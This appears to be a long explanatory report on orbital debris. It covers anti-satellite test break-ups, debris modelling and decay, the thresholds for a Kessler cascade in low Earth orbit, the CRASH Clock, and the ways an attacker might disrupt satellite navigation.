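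Interceptors easily exceed the threshold. *Investigating the risks of debris-generating ASAT tests in the presence of megaconstellations* (2021) models India's 2019 test with an effective energy of 130 million joules, or about 175 joules per gram for a 740 kg satellite. But the threshold assumes a hit on the main body. A fragment that punches through a solar panel keeps most of its energy.

### NASA's formula, and where it fails

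NASA's standard break-up model draws on explosions and collisions in orbit and on experiments on the ground, according to *Threat Level Estimation From Possible Break-Up Events In LEO* (2024). For a collision, the number of fragments longer than *L* metres is

*N* = 0.1 × *M*^0.75 × *L*^−1.71

where *M* is now the combined mass of the two objects in kilograms. NASA lists Fengyun-1C at 950 kg. For pieces larger than 10 cm, 950^0.75 is about 171 and 0.1^−1.71 is about 51, so *N* is about 880. Adding the mass of the interceptor brings it to roughly 900.

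Each tenfold reduction in the minimum size counted multiplies the number of pieces by 51, so the same break-up should produce about 45,000 pieces larger than 1 cm and 2.3 million larger than 1 mm. Doubling the mass raises the count by only 68%.

If the impact is below the threshold, the model replaces *M* with *mv*², with *v* in kilometres per second. Just below 40 joules per gram, *mv*² is only 8% of the satellite's mass, so the predicted number of fragments jumps almost sevenfold at the threshold. The change is presumably less abrupt in real satellites, so predictions for impacts near the threshold deserve little trust. *Simulations of orbital debris clouds due to breakup events* (2020) also points out that the model doesn't constrain the fragments' masses to add up to the mass of the objects that collided.

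The formula's estimate for Fengyun-1C was too low by a factor of about four. Trackers had catalogued 3,037 pieces by September 2010 and 3,533 by June 2022. The catalogue may include pieces smaller than 10 cm, which could explain much of the gap, because the formula gives nearly 2,900 pieces if the cut-off is 5 cm.

But Liou and Anz-Meador (2010), in *An Analysis of Recent Major Breakups in the Low Earth Orbit region*, also found more fragments between 10 and 20 cm than the model predicted, especially light ones. They point to the satellite's construction. It had two solar panels, each 4 m by 1.5 m, and was covered in insulation made of many thin layers, which can shred into many large pieces with very little mass.

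The excess probably continues at smaller sizes. Secure World Foundation's *The Persistent Problem of Orbital Debris* cites a NASA estimate of perhaps 150,000 pieces too small to track. If the estimate covers pieces down to about 1 cm, it is more than three times the number the formula gives.

There is much less data to check the formula against for fragments smaller than a centimetre. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) reports that its most sensitive radar measurements detect debris only down to 2 to 3 mm, and that direct measurements of millimetre-sized debris are lacking at altitudes between 600 and 1,000 km. NASA and Japan plan to test a new sensor on a cargo spacecraft in 2027, though it will fly no higher than 450 km. The estimate that each break-up produces millions of millimetre-sized fragments is still an extrapolation.

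### The destructive tests

Direct-ascent missiles have destroyed five satellites. Most of the figures below come from *The short-term effects of the Cosmos 1408 fragmentation* (Pardini and Anselmo, 2023), and the latest Fengyun-1C count comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The predictions column shows the results of applying NASA's formula to each satellite's mass alone.

| Satellite, country and year | Altitude | Mass | Predicted pieces over 10 cm | Catalogued pieces | Still in orbit | Effects |
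|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solwind, United States, 1985 | 525 km | 850 kg | 810 | 285 | None since 2004 | The last piece took about 19 years to fall |
| Fengyun-1C, China, 2007 | 865 km | 880–950 kg | 830–880 | 3,533 | Nearly 2,500 in April 2025 | Worst break-up on record, in a crowded region |
| USA-193, United States, 2008 | 249 km | 2,400 kg | 1,760 | 175 | None since October 2009 | Most debris fell within a few months |
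| Microsat-R, India, 2019 | 278 km | 740 kg | 730 | 130 | None since June 2022 | A few pieces stayed up for more than a year |
| Cosmos 1408, Russia, 2021 | 480 km | 1,750 kg | 1,390 | 1,764 | 806 in June 2022; few now | Space station crew took shelter; surges of close approaches |

USA-193 and Microsat-R may have broken into as many pieces as satellites with higher debris counts. Trackers can catalogue a fragment only after observing it well enough to work out its orbit and find it again, and much of the debris from a low test burns up before then. Trackers can miss debris in higher orbits too. When a Russian Briz-M rocket stage exploded in 2007, early observations suggested more than 1,000 detectable fragments. Liou and Anz-Meador report that only 92 had been catalogued by 2010 because of a shortage of staff and sensors.

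The formula seems to fit Cosmos 1408 well, since about 1,300 of the trackable pieces were larger than 10 cm, but some of that agreement may be luck. In *Cosmos 1408 Breakup Observations One Month Later*, McKnight and Shouppe (2021) thought the impact might have been slower than a typical hypervelocity collision and that an explosive charge may have helped break up the satellite. Pardini and Anselmo put the impact speed at 4.6 km/s, less than half the 9.8 km/s in India's test.

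After the test, the crew of the International Space Station took shelter in their docked capsules as the station passed through the debris. Pardini and Anselmo found that over the next six months, the cloud nearly doubled the number of catalogued objects crossing the station's path. It raised the number by about three quarters for China's Tiangong station and by an average of about 20% for Starlink. Russia's foreign ministry said the debris posed no threat, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, but that is hard to reconcile with these increases.

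Some satellites had far more close approaches to debris than the averages suggest. Cosmos 1408's orbit was tilted 82.6 degrees to the equator. Many imaging satellites have orbits tilted by about 97.4 degrees, the same slope travelled in the opposite direction. When the two orbital planes line up, a satellite meets the debris cloud head-on and passes each piece twice per orbit. eoPortal's *orbital debris* describes the resulting "conjunction squalls", with tens of thousands of close approaches in some weeks.

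Few pieces of Cosmos 1408 can still be in orbit. In April 2026 Secure World Foundation counted 2,773 pieces in orbit from all four countries' tests, and Fengyun-1C and the old Soviet tests could account for nearly all of them. Jonathan's Space Pages listed only eight pieces of anti-satellite debris in the lower part of LEO in November.

In the Soviet tests of exploding satellites between 1968 and 1982, nine attackers and four targets broke up, producing 916 catalogued pieces. In 2022, forty years after the last test, 409 of them were still in orbit.

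In September 1986, the United States crashed a spacecraft into the rocket stage that had launched it. They collided at 2.9 km/s, and the impact set off a self-destruct charge. The collision was at an altitude of only 220 km, so trackers catalogued just 18 fragments, and the last was gone by April 1987. No country is known to have destroyed a satellite since Cosmos 1408 was destroyed, and China's October 2026 test reportedly left no dangerous debris.

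### An accident at 790 km

In February 2009, Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 became the first two intact satellites to collide by accident. Iridium 33 weighed 560 kg and Cosmos 2251 about 900 kg. *Chain Reactions in Space* (Ballard, Song and Zhu, 2025) gives the impact speed as 11.7 km/s. The impact energy was about 43,000 joules per gram as the break-up model measures it, more than a thousand times the model's threshold.

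The number of trackable fragments did not rise in proportion to the extra energy. The formula does not account for energy above the threshold, and for a combined mass of 1,460 kg it predicts about 1,200 pieces larger than 10 cm. Trackers had catalogued 1,875 by September 2010, and the total later passed 2,300. Fengyun-1C, hit by a much lighter object, left about 50% more. The two satellites may only have clipped each other, in which case much of the energy would not have gone into breaking them up.

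The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009) noted that the region between 700 and 1,000 km, where the accident happened, was already crowded because debris lasts so long there, and that the new fragments would add to an existing peak just below 800 km. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025), this collision and the Chinese test together more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 km. Even without further collisions, these two events changed the region for decades.

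### How fragments spread

A break-up pushes fragments in all directions, and a small change in speed makes a large change in orbit. If a fragment in a circular orbit gains a little speed Δ*v* in its direction of travel, the far side of its orbit rises by about 4*r*Δ*v*/*v*, where *r* is its distance from the Earth's centre and *v* its original speed. At the height of Cosmos 1408, each extra 100 metres per second raises the far side by about 360 km.

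NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* reported in 2022 that some fragments of Cosmos 1408 reached an altitude of 1,440 km. A fragment of a satellite orbiting at 480 km can reach that height by gaining only about 245 metres per second, or 3% of the satellite's speed. Debris from Fengyun-1C spread between 300 and 2,000 km. A test can therefore endanger satellites many hundreds of kilometres above its target.

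A fragment thrown upward still comes back on every orbit to roughly the height where the satellite broke up. Most of the drag acts near this low point and gradually lowers the orbit's high point. Fragments pushed backward dip below the break-up height. After a break-up at 249 km, a piece that loses about 35 metres per second will sink to 130 km on the other side of the Earth and burn up almost at once.

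Debris from low-altitude tests falls out of orbit much sooner than debris from high-altitude ones, though some can stay up for years. Within six months of India's test, 69% of the catalogued pieces had fallen, but 23 were still in orbit after nine months. The last came down in June 2022, more than three years after the test.

The cloud also spreads into a ring within days, because fragments in higher orbits take longer to circle the Earth and fall behind the others. The Earth's bulge at the equator then rotates the fragments' orbital planes at slightly different rates, and over years the ring widens into a shell around the planet. Debris from Fengyun-1C and Cosmos 2251 spread this way. Cosmos 1408's orbit passed close to the poles, which makes this rotation slow, and Pardini and Anselmo expected most of its debris to fall out of orbit before a full shell could form.

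### What decides how long debris stays

For a fragment in a nearly circular orbit, drag reduces the radius *r* at a rate of

d*r*/d*t* = −*C* × (*A*/*m*) × *ρ* × √(GM*r*)

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *A* is the area the fragment presents to it, *m* is the fragment's mass, and *C* is a drag coefficient of about 2. The last term hardly changes within low Earth orbit. What matters is the air density, which depends on height and the Sun, and the fragment's area for its mass, which depends on its shape and material.

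Altitude has the largest effect on how long debris stays in orbit. In a standard model of the atmosphere, air density falls by a factor of about 37 between 300 and 500 km, and by another factor of about 46 between 500 and 800 km. A fragment that lasts three weeks at 300 km should last about two years at 500 km and about a century at 800 km.

Shape can change these figures greatly. A solid aluminium ball 10 cm across has an area of about 0.006 square metres per kilogram. Liou and Anz-Meador give about 0.2 for a piece of solar panel and between 1 and 18 for insulation. At the same height, the panel would sink more than 30 times as fast as the ball, and the lightest insulation about 3,000 times as fast.

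The 2009 collision tested this because it broke up two different satellites at the same place and time. Iridium 33 contained a lot of lightweight composite material, and its fragments had about three times as much area for their mass as the model predicted. Cosmos 2251's fragments fitted the model well. Liou and Anz-Meador therefore expected half of Iridium's debris to fall by 2015 and half of Cosmos's by 2022. Satellites built from modern materials may break into more pieces, many of which will fall sooner.

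Even a small difference in altitude affects how long debris stays in orbit. In November 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages listed 761 pieces of collision debris in orbit. Even if all of it came from Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, less than a third of those satellites' catalogued debris remained. Fengyun-1C broke up only 75 km higher, yet about 70% of its catalogued debris was still in orbit after 18 years.

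Solar activity increases drag, which makes all of these forecasts uncertain. David reported that more than 570 catalogued pieces from the Chinese test and the 2009 collision had fallen by mid-2012, and that the rate was increasing as solar activity rose.

In 2010, Liou and Anz-Meador forecast that half of Fengyun-1C's debris would be gone by 2024. That was too optimistic, probably in part because the solar cycle that peaked in 2014 was the weakest in about a century. Cosmos 1408 broke up when solar activity was rising toward a stronger peak, which helped clear its debris. The same test just before a period of low solar activity would leave fragments in orbit for longer.

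Solar activity may also be thinning out smaller debris by increasing drag. NASA's radars recorded a slight fall from 2021 to 2025 in the number of pieces between 6 mm and 1 cm at altitudes of 700 to 750 km. But they also recorded significant increases in some other regions, particularly busy ones, so drag is not removing debris everywhere as fast as it is being added.

Atmospheric drag is too weak to clear debris at the altitude of the navigation satellites, so fragments there would stay in orbit longer than anyone could plan for. CSET reports shorter average debris lifetimes in medium Earth orbit than in some other high orbits, but attributes this to operators moving old satellites out of the way, which they cannot do with fragments.

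A fragment of Fengyun-1C would have needed an extra 1.9 km/s to get from low orbit to the altitude of the navigation satellites, far more than the boost that sent pieces of Cosmos 1408 to 1,440 km. Lasting debris among the navigation satellites would have to come from a break-up in or near their orbits. That debris would spread over a shell with about 14 times the area of one at 800 km, so each fragment would be less likely to hit anything, but the debris would remain a hazard indefinitely.

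## Can satellite collisions set off a runaway cascade?

Debris from one break-up can hit another satellite and break that up too. If collisions create fragments faster than atmospheric drag removes them, debris will keep accumulating even if nobody fires another weapon. This is called a Kessler cascade, after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler. Parts of low Earth orbit may already hold enough large objects to sustain one, but it would take decades or centuries to develop.

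### The argument of 1978

In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais compared satellites to the asteroid belt, which some theories explain by repeated collisions. They argued that every collision in orbit would create fragments that make further collisions more likely. The resulting belt of debris could become a greater hazard to spacecraft than natural meteoroids.

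Collisions increase faster than other sources of debris. If the number of objects in orbit doubles, about twice as many will explode, but four times as many pairs can collide. The 1978 catalogue held 3,866 objects, for which the two scientists expected one catastrophic collision every 77 years. By 2009 the catalogue had grown to about 13,000 objects, and *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, 2009) estimated one every eight years.

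The prediction has held up fairly well. When the number of objects in orbit was assumed to grow at close to the actual rate, the 1978 model predicted two catastrophic collisions by 2009. One had occurred, between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, along with three milder collisions since 1991. Kessler acknowledged that these numbers are too small to prove much.

Kessler was less happy with how the public understood his idea, and wrote that he never meant a cascade lasting only days or months. The phrase "Kessler Syndrome" had become popular after a colleague, John Gabbard, used it while talking to a reporter.

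### Fragments gained and fragments lost

A simple balance shows when a cascade can sustain itself. Take a band of orbits with *N* satellites, a number that operators keep constant by replacing losses, and *F* fragments heavy enough to shatter a satellite. Suppose that

- each fragment has a chance *c* per year of hitting any given satellite,
- each break-up makes *n* new heavy fragments, and
- a fragment stays in the band for *L* years on average before drag removes it.

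Collisions then add *ncNF* fragments a year and drag removes *F*/*L*, so the number of fragments changes at a rate of

d*F*/d*t* = *ncNF* − *F*/*L* = *F* × (*ncN* − 1/*L*)

The sign depends only on the bracket, which is zero when

*N** = 1/(*ncL*)

The amount of debris shrinks if there are fewer satellites than this critical number and grows if there are more, with growth speeding up as debris accumulates. An epidemic works the same way. The number of new fragments that each fragment causes before it falls, *ncNL*, corresponds to the number of people each infected person infects.

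An example with invented numbers shows why height matters so much. In it, *c* is one in 10 million, *n* is 100, and each of three bands holds 1,000 satellites.

| Band | Life of a fragment | Chance that it shatters a satellite before it falls | New fragments per old one | Critical number of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 years | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 100 years | 1% | 1 | 1,000 |
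| High | 1,000 years | about 10% | about 10 | 100 |

1,000 satellites are a tenth of the critical number in the low band but ten times the critical number in the high band, only because fragments stay in orbit longer in the high band and have more time to hit a satellite.

Crossing the threshold causes debris to grow slowly. With 2,000 satellites in the middle band, collisions add 2% to the fragments each year and drag removes 1%, so the debris grows by 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double.

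Satellites can also hit each other, which adds some number of fragments, *sN*², every year however little debris there is. Below the critical number, the debris then settles at

*F* = *sN*²*L* / (1 − *N*/*N**)

The numerator is the amount of debris that collisions between satellites would sustain on their own. Collisions between fragments and satellites double that amount when *N* is half the critical number and multiply it by ten when *N* is 90% of the critical number. At the critical number the formula gives infinity, meaning the amount of debris never levels off.

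### Where the thresholds are

Kessler and Anz-Meador (2001), in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, showed how to calculate this balance for real orbits and defined two thresholds. Above the runaway threshold, *N**, the number of fragments increases without limit. Between the lower, unstable threshold and *N**, it rises from today's level but eventually settles at a higher one.

To find *N**, start with a thin shell at a distance *r* from the Earth's centre. The thicker the shell, the longer a fragment takes to sink through it, but the more room there is to miss a satellite. These two effects cancel, leaving

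*N** = 4π*r*³*vρC* / (*nW*(*m*/*A*)*Vσ*)

The numerator contains the orbital speed *v*, the air density *ρ* and the drag coefficient *C*. In the denominator, *m*/*A* is a fragment's mass per unit area, *V* is the average collision speed of about 7.5 km/s, and *σ* is the area within which a fragment and a satellite collide. *W*, about 1.1, corrects for orbits that are not quite circular.

Air density is the only quantity here that changes much with height, and it falls so steeply that the critical number at 800 km is about a fortieth of that at 500 km.

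*n* has to be estimated from real break-ups. In 2001 the best evidence was the break-up of Solwind, a satellite that the United States destroyed in 1985, because trackers had watched nearly all its catalogued fragments fall out of orbit. Kessler and Anz-Meador concluded that a break-up produces about 90 fragments heavy enough to shatter a similar satellite. Using the catalogue of February 1999, they found that the regions at altitudes of 800 to 970 km and 1,300 to 1,420 km were above the runaway threshold.

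It was doubtful that the lower of those regions was past the runaway threshold. Nearly half the large objects in orbit were spent rocket stages, and nobody had data on what happens when something hits one at orbital speed. Stages that had exploded produced fewer fragments, and those fragments fell sooner. If collisions with stages produce similar debris, stages matter only about a tenth as much as satellites, and no region below 1,020 km was past the threshold. They wrote that the truth lay somewhere between the two cases.

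Hugh Lewis, a debris researcher now at the University of Birmingham, and Kessler repeated the calculation with better data in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (2025). The six break-ups they studied, two of them on the ground, each produced between 25 and 145 heavy fragments, and they used the median of 112. With their figures for today's objects, the unstable threshold is about an eighth of the runaway threshold.

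The new data moved the thresholds very little, but the number of objects below 1,020 km had grown from just over 1,000 to more than 12,000. Lewis and Kessler found that nearly all altitudes from 520 to 1,000 km were now above the runaway threshold. Leaving out the rocket stages no longer helped, because the average satellite had become larger than the average stage.

But they assumed that satellites cannot dodge. They had reasons to doubt how much dodging helps: radars miss small objects, new fragments take time to catalogue, and satellites that keep changing course are harder to track. Still, many of the objects they counted were Starlinks, which dodge routinely. Lewis himself has since written that the assumption probably made the 2025 results too pessimistic.

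### Allowing for satellites that dodge

In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) added collision avoidance to the model and asked a narrower question: if a company maintained a constellation forever in otherwise empty orbits, would the amount of debris from its own satellites grow?

He assumed that dodging always works and removes 99% of the collision risk. In his model, each satellite works for five years, and 1% fail. The rest use their engines to descend and can dodge all the way down. He also tested a weaker rule that lets a retired satellite drift for up to five years.

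Most of the collision risk in a constellation can come from dead satellites. Suppose a constellation has 1,000 working satellites, two fail each year, and each dead one takes 100 years to fall out of orbit. Eventually 200 dead satellites will share the orbit with the working ones. If the working satellites avoid 99% of collisions, all 1,000 together are as dangerous as 10 that cannot steer. Under these assumptions, the 200 dead satellites account for about 95% of the risk.

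In his first calculation, which covered 14 constellations, two exceeded the runaway threshold and five more exceeded the unstable threshold. He then added two proposed constellations and tried other plausible satellite designs. His main result was that six of the 16 may exceed the runaway threshold, though this is more certain for some of the six than for others, and that three more may exceed the unstable threshold.

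| Constellation | Planned satellites | When it exceeds the runaway threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | 1,000,000 | In the first calculation |
| Guowang (China) | 12,992 | In the first calculation |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | With 300 satellites at 1,800 km, the fewest that its plan implies |
| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | 20,000 | If its satellites are as large as Starlinks |
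| Starcloud | 87,996 | If its satellites have at least twice the mass and area of its first one |
| Cinnamon and Semaphore (E-Space) | 453,963 | If its satellites have no engines |

The limits are much stricter at high altitudes. For satellites the size of those in Project Sunrise, Lewis's formula gives a runaway threshold of about 40,000 satellites at 700 km but only about seven at 1,800 km. The unstable threshold at 1,800 km is less than one satellite, although the paper's text swaps the two figures for that altitude.

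The number of satellites in a constellation is therefore a poor predictor of whether it exceeds either threshold. Eutelsat Next, with 528 planned satellites, exceeds the unstable threshold, while a Starlink system for mobile phones, with 15,000 larger satellites, stays below both thresholds. The other two constellations that exceed only the unstable threshold are OneWeb and the third generation of Starlink.

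Lewis describes his results as optimistic, and they mostly are, because he leaves out all existing debris, every other constellation, explosions, and fragments too light to shatter a satellite. Real collision avoidance is also imperfect. But he makes one pessimistic assumption, that every failed satellite is unable to steer or descend. He notes that relatively few Starlink failures have been of that kind.

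"Runaway" also has a special meaning here, which is that the number of fragments would grow without limit over infinite time if operators kept replacing their satellites. A constellation slightly above the threshold might produce only a slow rise in debris during the lifetimes of the people who approved it.

### Chance and the launch rate

These calculations use averages, but collisions happen at random. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (Behera, Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) examines what happens very close to the runaway threshold, where collisions create debris at almost the same rate that drag removes it. Exactly at the threshold, random variation alone gives the debris a one in ten chance of growing tenfold, though it eventually dies out. Just above the threshold, the debris may either run away or disappear.

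This result is interesting but probably not important for planning. In Behera and colleagues' example with 500,000 fragments, luck makes a difference only within a few millionths of the threshold, and it acts over periods far longer than a fragment's life. They also assume that a collision between a fragment and a satellite makes just one new dangerous fragment. Luck would matter more if each collision made a hundred, but even then, nobody knows the threshold to anything like a few millionths.

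In *Averting 'Gravity'*, Gopalan and Honnappa (2026) assume that satellites and their operators can handle only so many collision warnings at once, so a growing share goes unanswered as fragments multiply. In their model, an orbit can then have two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot, and launching too fast tips it from the first into the second.

A runaway cascade is harder to reverse than to avoid. In one example, the orbit tips into a cascade when launches exceed 2.51 per unit of time, but recovers only after they fall by 26%. If satellites dodge collisions more reliably, the tipping point rises to 3.19, but launches must then fall by 39% for the orbit to recover. Just before the orbit tips, 99% of satellites complete their missions, compared with only 17% at a launch rate of 4.

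If launches increase slowly past the tipping point, the number of fragments stays low for a while before it jumps, so an operator watching only the debris would notice too late. Gopalan and Honnappa suggest limiting launches based on the number of fragments. Limiting them based on the number of satellites makes matters worse, because every satellite that debris destroys would make room for another launch.

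The model uses illustrative numbers, so it doesn't show how many launches a real orbit can support. Its debris also settles at a high level instead of growing forever. Both the model and Lewis's work suggest that the launch rate deserves attention before the debris count rises, but neither gives a deadline for action.

### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics can accept all this mathematics and still think that people worry too much about a cascade. Their strongest argument is that it would develop slowly. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, are worried about the state of low orbit but expect a cascade to take decades to centuries to develop. According to New Space Economy's *Debris or Destiny* (2026), Lewis calls low orbit "stressed and losing resilience" but acknowledges that a cascade is not imminent.

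Experience so far supports doubts about a runaway cascade, since nobody has yet observed anything that looks like one. The 2009 collision happened at a height that the 2025 calculation puts well above the runaway threshold, yet more than two thirds of its catalogued debris has already fallen. This doesn't refute the calculation, because light pieces fall first and only the heavy ones count towards a cascade.

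A cascade in the lower orbits would also need continued launches to sustain it. The thresholds are based on the assumption that operators replace every satellite they lose. If launches to 550 km stopped, drag would bring down both the satellites and most of the fragments within years to a few decades, and the cascade would stop because too few objects would be left to collide.

The dead satellites and rocket stages at 900 km will stay there for centuries, regardless of future launches. Kessler and Anz-Meador estimated that heavy fragments at around 970 km need a few hundred years to sink to about 800 km, and that those above 1,350 km need about 8,000 years to reach 1,000 km. Because debris mostly spreads downward, a cascade in low orbit would not spread up to the navigation satellites.

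The sceptics are right that a cascade would be slow, which makes it a poor reason to expect sudden disaster. But slowness is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because debris that made a high orbit unusable would last at least as long as it took to build up.

### If operators lose control

Satellite operators have years to respond to growing amounts of debris in peacetime, but in a war they might quickly lose the ability to dodge it, within hours, if an enemy attacked their ground stations, satellites or the radars that track debris.

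Satellites depend more every year on manoeuvring to avoid collisions. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Is low Earth orbit getting too crowded*, 1.4% of satellites made more than 10 avoidance manoeuvres a month in early 2025, up from 0.2% in 2019. Thiele and colleagues report that Starlink satellites made 148,696 such manoeuvres between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes across the fleet.

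The same team devised the CRASH (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) Clock to measure this dependence. It estimates how soon two tracked objects in low Earth orbit would come close enough for a possible collision if every satellite stopped manoeuvring.

The method treats satellites like molecules of a gas. The team divides low orbit into shells 1 km thick and counts the objects in each. In a shell of volume *U* that holds *d* satellites per cubic kilometre, the expected number of encounters per second is

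½ × *d*² × *A* × *V* × *U*

Here *V* is the average speed at which satellites meet, about 10 km/s, and *A* is the area around a satellite that counts as too close. The factor of one half avoids counting each pair twice. The team adds similar terms for debris and rocket stages and sums over all the shells. The clock is one divided by the total rate.

In June 2025 the busiest Starlink shell, about 30 km thick, held roughly 3,600 satellites. If a pass within 10 metres counts as a possible collision, the formula gives one every 11 days in that shell alone.

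Early reports put the clock at 121 days for 2018 and 2.8 days for June 2025, but the team has since revised the calculation. The values below come from the revised paper and the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page, and the daily chances are calculated from these values.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
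| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

These chances apply to low orbit as a whole. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* described the 17% as the risk to an average satellite, but that risk would be thousands of times smaller.

The clock counts any two satellites that pass within 10 metres of each other, although many of them would miss. Thiele and colleagues chose that distance because a modern Starlink satellite is about 29 metres long and could tumble if its operator lost control. With a distance of 4.8 metres, which is closer to the average size of satellites in large constellations, the clock for June 2025 rises from 5.5 to 23 days, and the 2018 value rises to 701 days. The clock's absolute value is therefore uncertain by a factor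 of at least four, but it falls steeply after 2018 at either distance.

Another objection is that satellites in a constellation don't move at random. Operators arrange them to pass each other safely, and that order would take time to break down. The team tested this by simulating the actual orbits, and found that the rate of close approaches was within a factor of two of the formula's prediction. That is reassuring, although the test covered approaches within 1 km and 100 metres, not within 10 metres. In one run, a piece of debris passed less than 30 metres from a satellite within three hours.

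Every satellite also seems unlikely to stop working at once. Starlink satellites plan avoidance manoeuvres without human involvement, so losing contact with the ground might not disable them immediately, though they would still need fresh tracking data. During the solar storm of May 2024, nearly half the working satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days, and unpredictable drag made collision risks very difficult to assess. No disaster followed, but operators could still command their satellites.

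On the other side, the clock ignores debris too small to track, which could disable satellites well before two tracked objects met.

### Why one collision is not a cascade

The CRASH Clock measures the time until the first possible collision. Thiele and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure when a runaway cascade would start. They compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill because it would leave lasting debris that other spacecraft would have to work around.

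Suppose two Starlinks collide in that shell of 3,600 satellites, and none of the others can dodge. The collision produces 224 heavy fragments, 112 from each satellite. With an average area of 37 square metres per Starlink, each fragment has about a one in 570 chance per year of hitting one. By this rough calculation, the fragments together would cause another break-up about once every two and a half years, or less often if many hit only solar panels.

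In the meantime, uncontrolled satellites would keep running into each other. If nobody regained control for months, there could be several collisions, or even dozens, before debris from the first one shattered anything, so the early damage would come from separate accidents. Drag would gradually reduce the danger by bringing down the uncontrolled satellites.

Fragments too small to shatter a satellite would start disabling others sooner.

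### What a campaign of intercepts would add

If one side destroyed *K* satellites a year, the number of fragments gained each year would rise by *nK*. Suppose that 50 intercepts create 5,000 heavy fragments in the invented middle band, where the critical number is 1,000 satellites.

- If 500 satellites remain in service, those fragments cause a break-up about every four years at first. Drag still wins, and the added debris halves in about 140 years.
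- If operators maintain 2,000 satellites, the fragments cause about one break-up a year at first, and the debris keeps growing.

Anti-satellite intercepts determine the initial amount of debris in an orbit. Whether that amount then grows depends on how many satellites are there, how well they avoid collisions and how long fragments stay in orbit.

A war could also lower the runaway threshold by leaving satellites unable to steer. In the earlier example based on Lewis's assumptions, 1,000 working satellites and 200 dead ones were as dangerous as 210 that could not steer. If none of them could steer, all 1,200 would count, so the constellation could be only about a sixth as large before it reached the threshold. The threshold would rise again once operators regained control, but satellites that failed permanently, for instance from the radiation of a nuclear explosion, would raise the risk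 until they fell out of orbit.

Researchers have modelled parts of this, including the debris from single anti-satellite tests and its effect on large constellations. The CRASH Clock covers what happens after satellites lose the ability to dodge, but only up to the first possible collision. Gopalan and Honnappa's model includes dodging that fails as debris accumulates. However, the threshold models described here treat break-ups as accidents. None combines a burst of deliberate intercepts with a sudden loss of tracking and control, and Lewis's leaves out small debris that disables working satellites. The figures above for a campaign illustrate the balance and are not forecasts.

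Kessler warned in 2009 that anti-satellite warfare, or very large constellations, could create conditions in which one failure led to many others over a time "much shorter than years". This is the only case in which he expected a fast cascade, and he gave no calculation for it.

After the shooting, a country that relied on its satellites would want to replace its losses quickly. In the lower orbits, those replacements would sustain a cascade by giving the debris more satellites to hit.

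## Could an attack switch off satellite navigation and timing worldwide?

A debris cascade in low Earth orbit would not switch off GPS. GPS satellites fly far higher, at about 20,200 km, according to Payload's *Alternative Navigation Systems to GPS*. Break-ups in low orbit don't push fragments nearly hard enough to reach them.

Even debris from destroyed navigation satellites would pose little danger to the remaining ones, because the satellites orbit in such a large volume of space. If an attacker shattered 30 of them, each weighing two tonnes, NASA's break-up formula gives about 2.4 million pieces larger than 1 cm. Spread through a layer 2,500 km thick, those pieces would together have roughly a one in 4,000 chance per year of hitting a given satellite with an area of 20 square metres.

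An attacker would have to target the navigation systems directly to cause a worldwide outage. Most of the attacks that could work fastest are also the easiest to reverse.

| Attack | What it requires | Time to take effect | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying satellites | A weapon for each satellite, able to reach 20,000 km | Hours to days with missiles; minutes if weapons are already beside their targets | No |
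| Jamming from orbit | Several powerful transmitters in high orbits | Seconds | Yes, when the jamming stops |
| Hacking ground control | Access to closely guarded systems | Possibly minutes, once inside | Usually; accidental failures have lasted hours to a week |
| Destroying ground control | Strikes on the main and backup centres | Days to weeks, as accuracy fades | Yes, by rebuilding |
| Radiation | A nuclear explosion in the right part of space | Seconds to months | No |

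### Destroying the satellites

A missile fired straight up with just enough power to reach the navigation satellites at 20,200 km takes about two hours to get there. One powerful enough to reach 30,000 km, as China's 2013 launch did, would pass them after a little over an hour. *Limits of the Chinese Antisatellite Threat to the United States* (Sankaran, 2014) describes how expectation of that launch alone prompted American reports of a coming threat to GPS.

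Each missile can destroy only one satellite, and GPS has about 30. The *2020 SPS performance standard*, which sets out what the US government promises civilian users, lists 24 main positions in six orbital planes, and extra satellites make up the rest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaggregation* argues that disabling the system would be difficult and slow, so the United States would have ample time to react.

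Two writers in the trade magazine SpaceNews expected China to have enough weapons in orbit within a few years to destroy or jam all the GPS satellites at once, according to the RNT Foundation's *GPS Likely Vulnerable to ASATs this Decade* (2021). The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS.

The disagreement is over whether an attacker could put a weapon near every satellite in advance. Moving between orbital planes takes so much fuel that the attacker would probably have to launch into each of GPS's six planes separately. Trackers would probably notice 30 unexplained satellites gathering beside the GPS satellites, though they might not be able to prove their purpose.

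A nuclear explosion in low orbit would be an unreliable way to disable navigation satellites. The electrons it releases travel along the magnetic field lines on which they start. A field line that reaches 20,200 km above the equator, the altitude of GPS satellites, crosses low orbit at a magnetic latitude of about 60 degrees. An explosion over the tropics would therefore put most of its electrons on field lines that stay much lower.

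An explosion nearer the poles, or in medium Earth orbit, could add radiation where the navigation satellites fly. These satellites already orbit in the outer Van Allen belt, so their builders give them much more protection than a cheap broadband satellite has. Nobody outside the programmes can say with confidence how much more radiation they would survive.

### What users lose as satellites disappear

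As satellites disappear, timing outlasts positioning, because a fixed timing receiver needs only one satellite in view and a moving receiver needs four.

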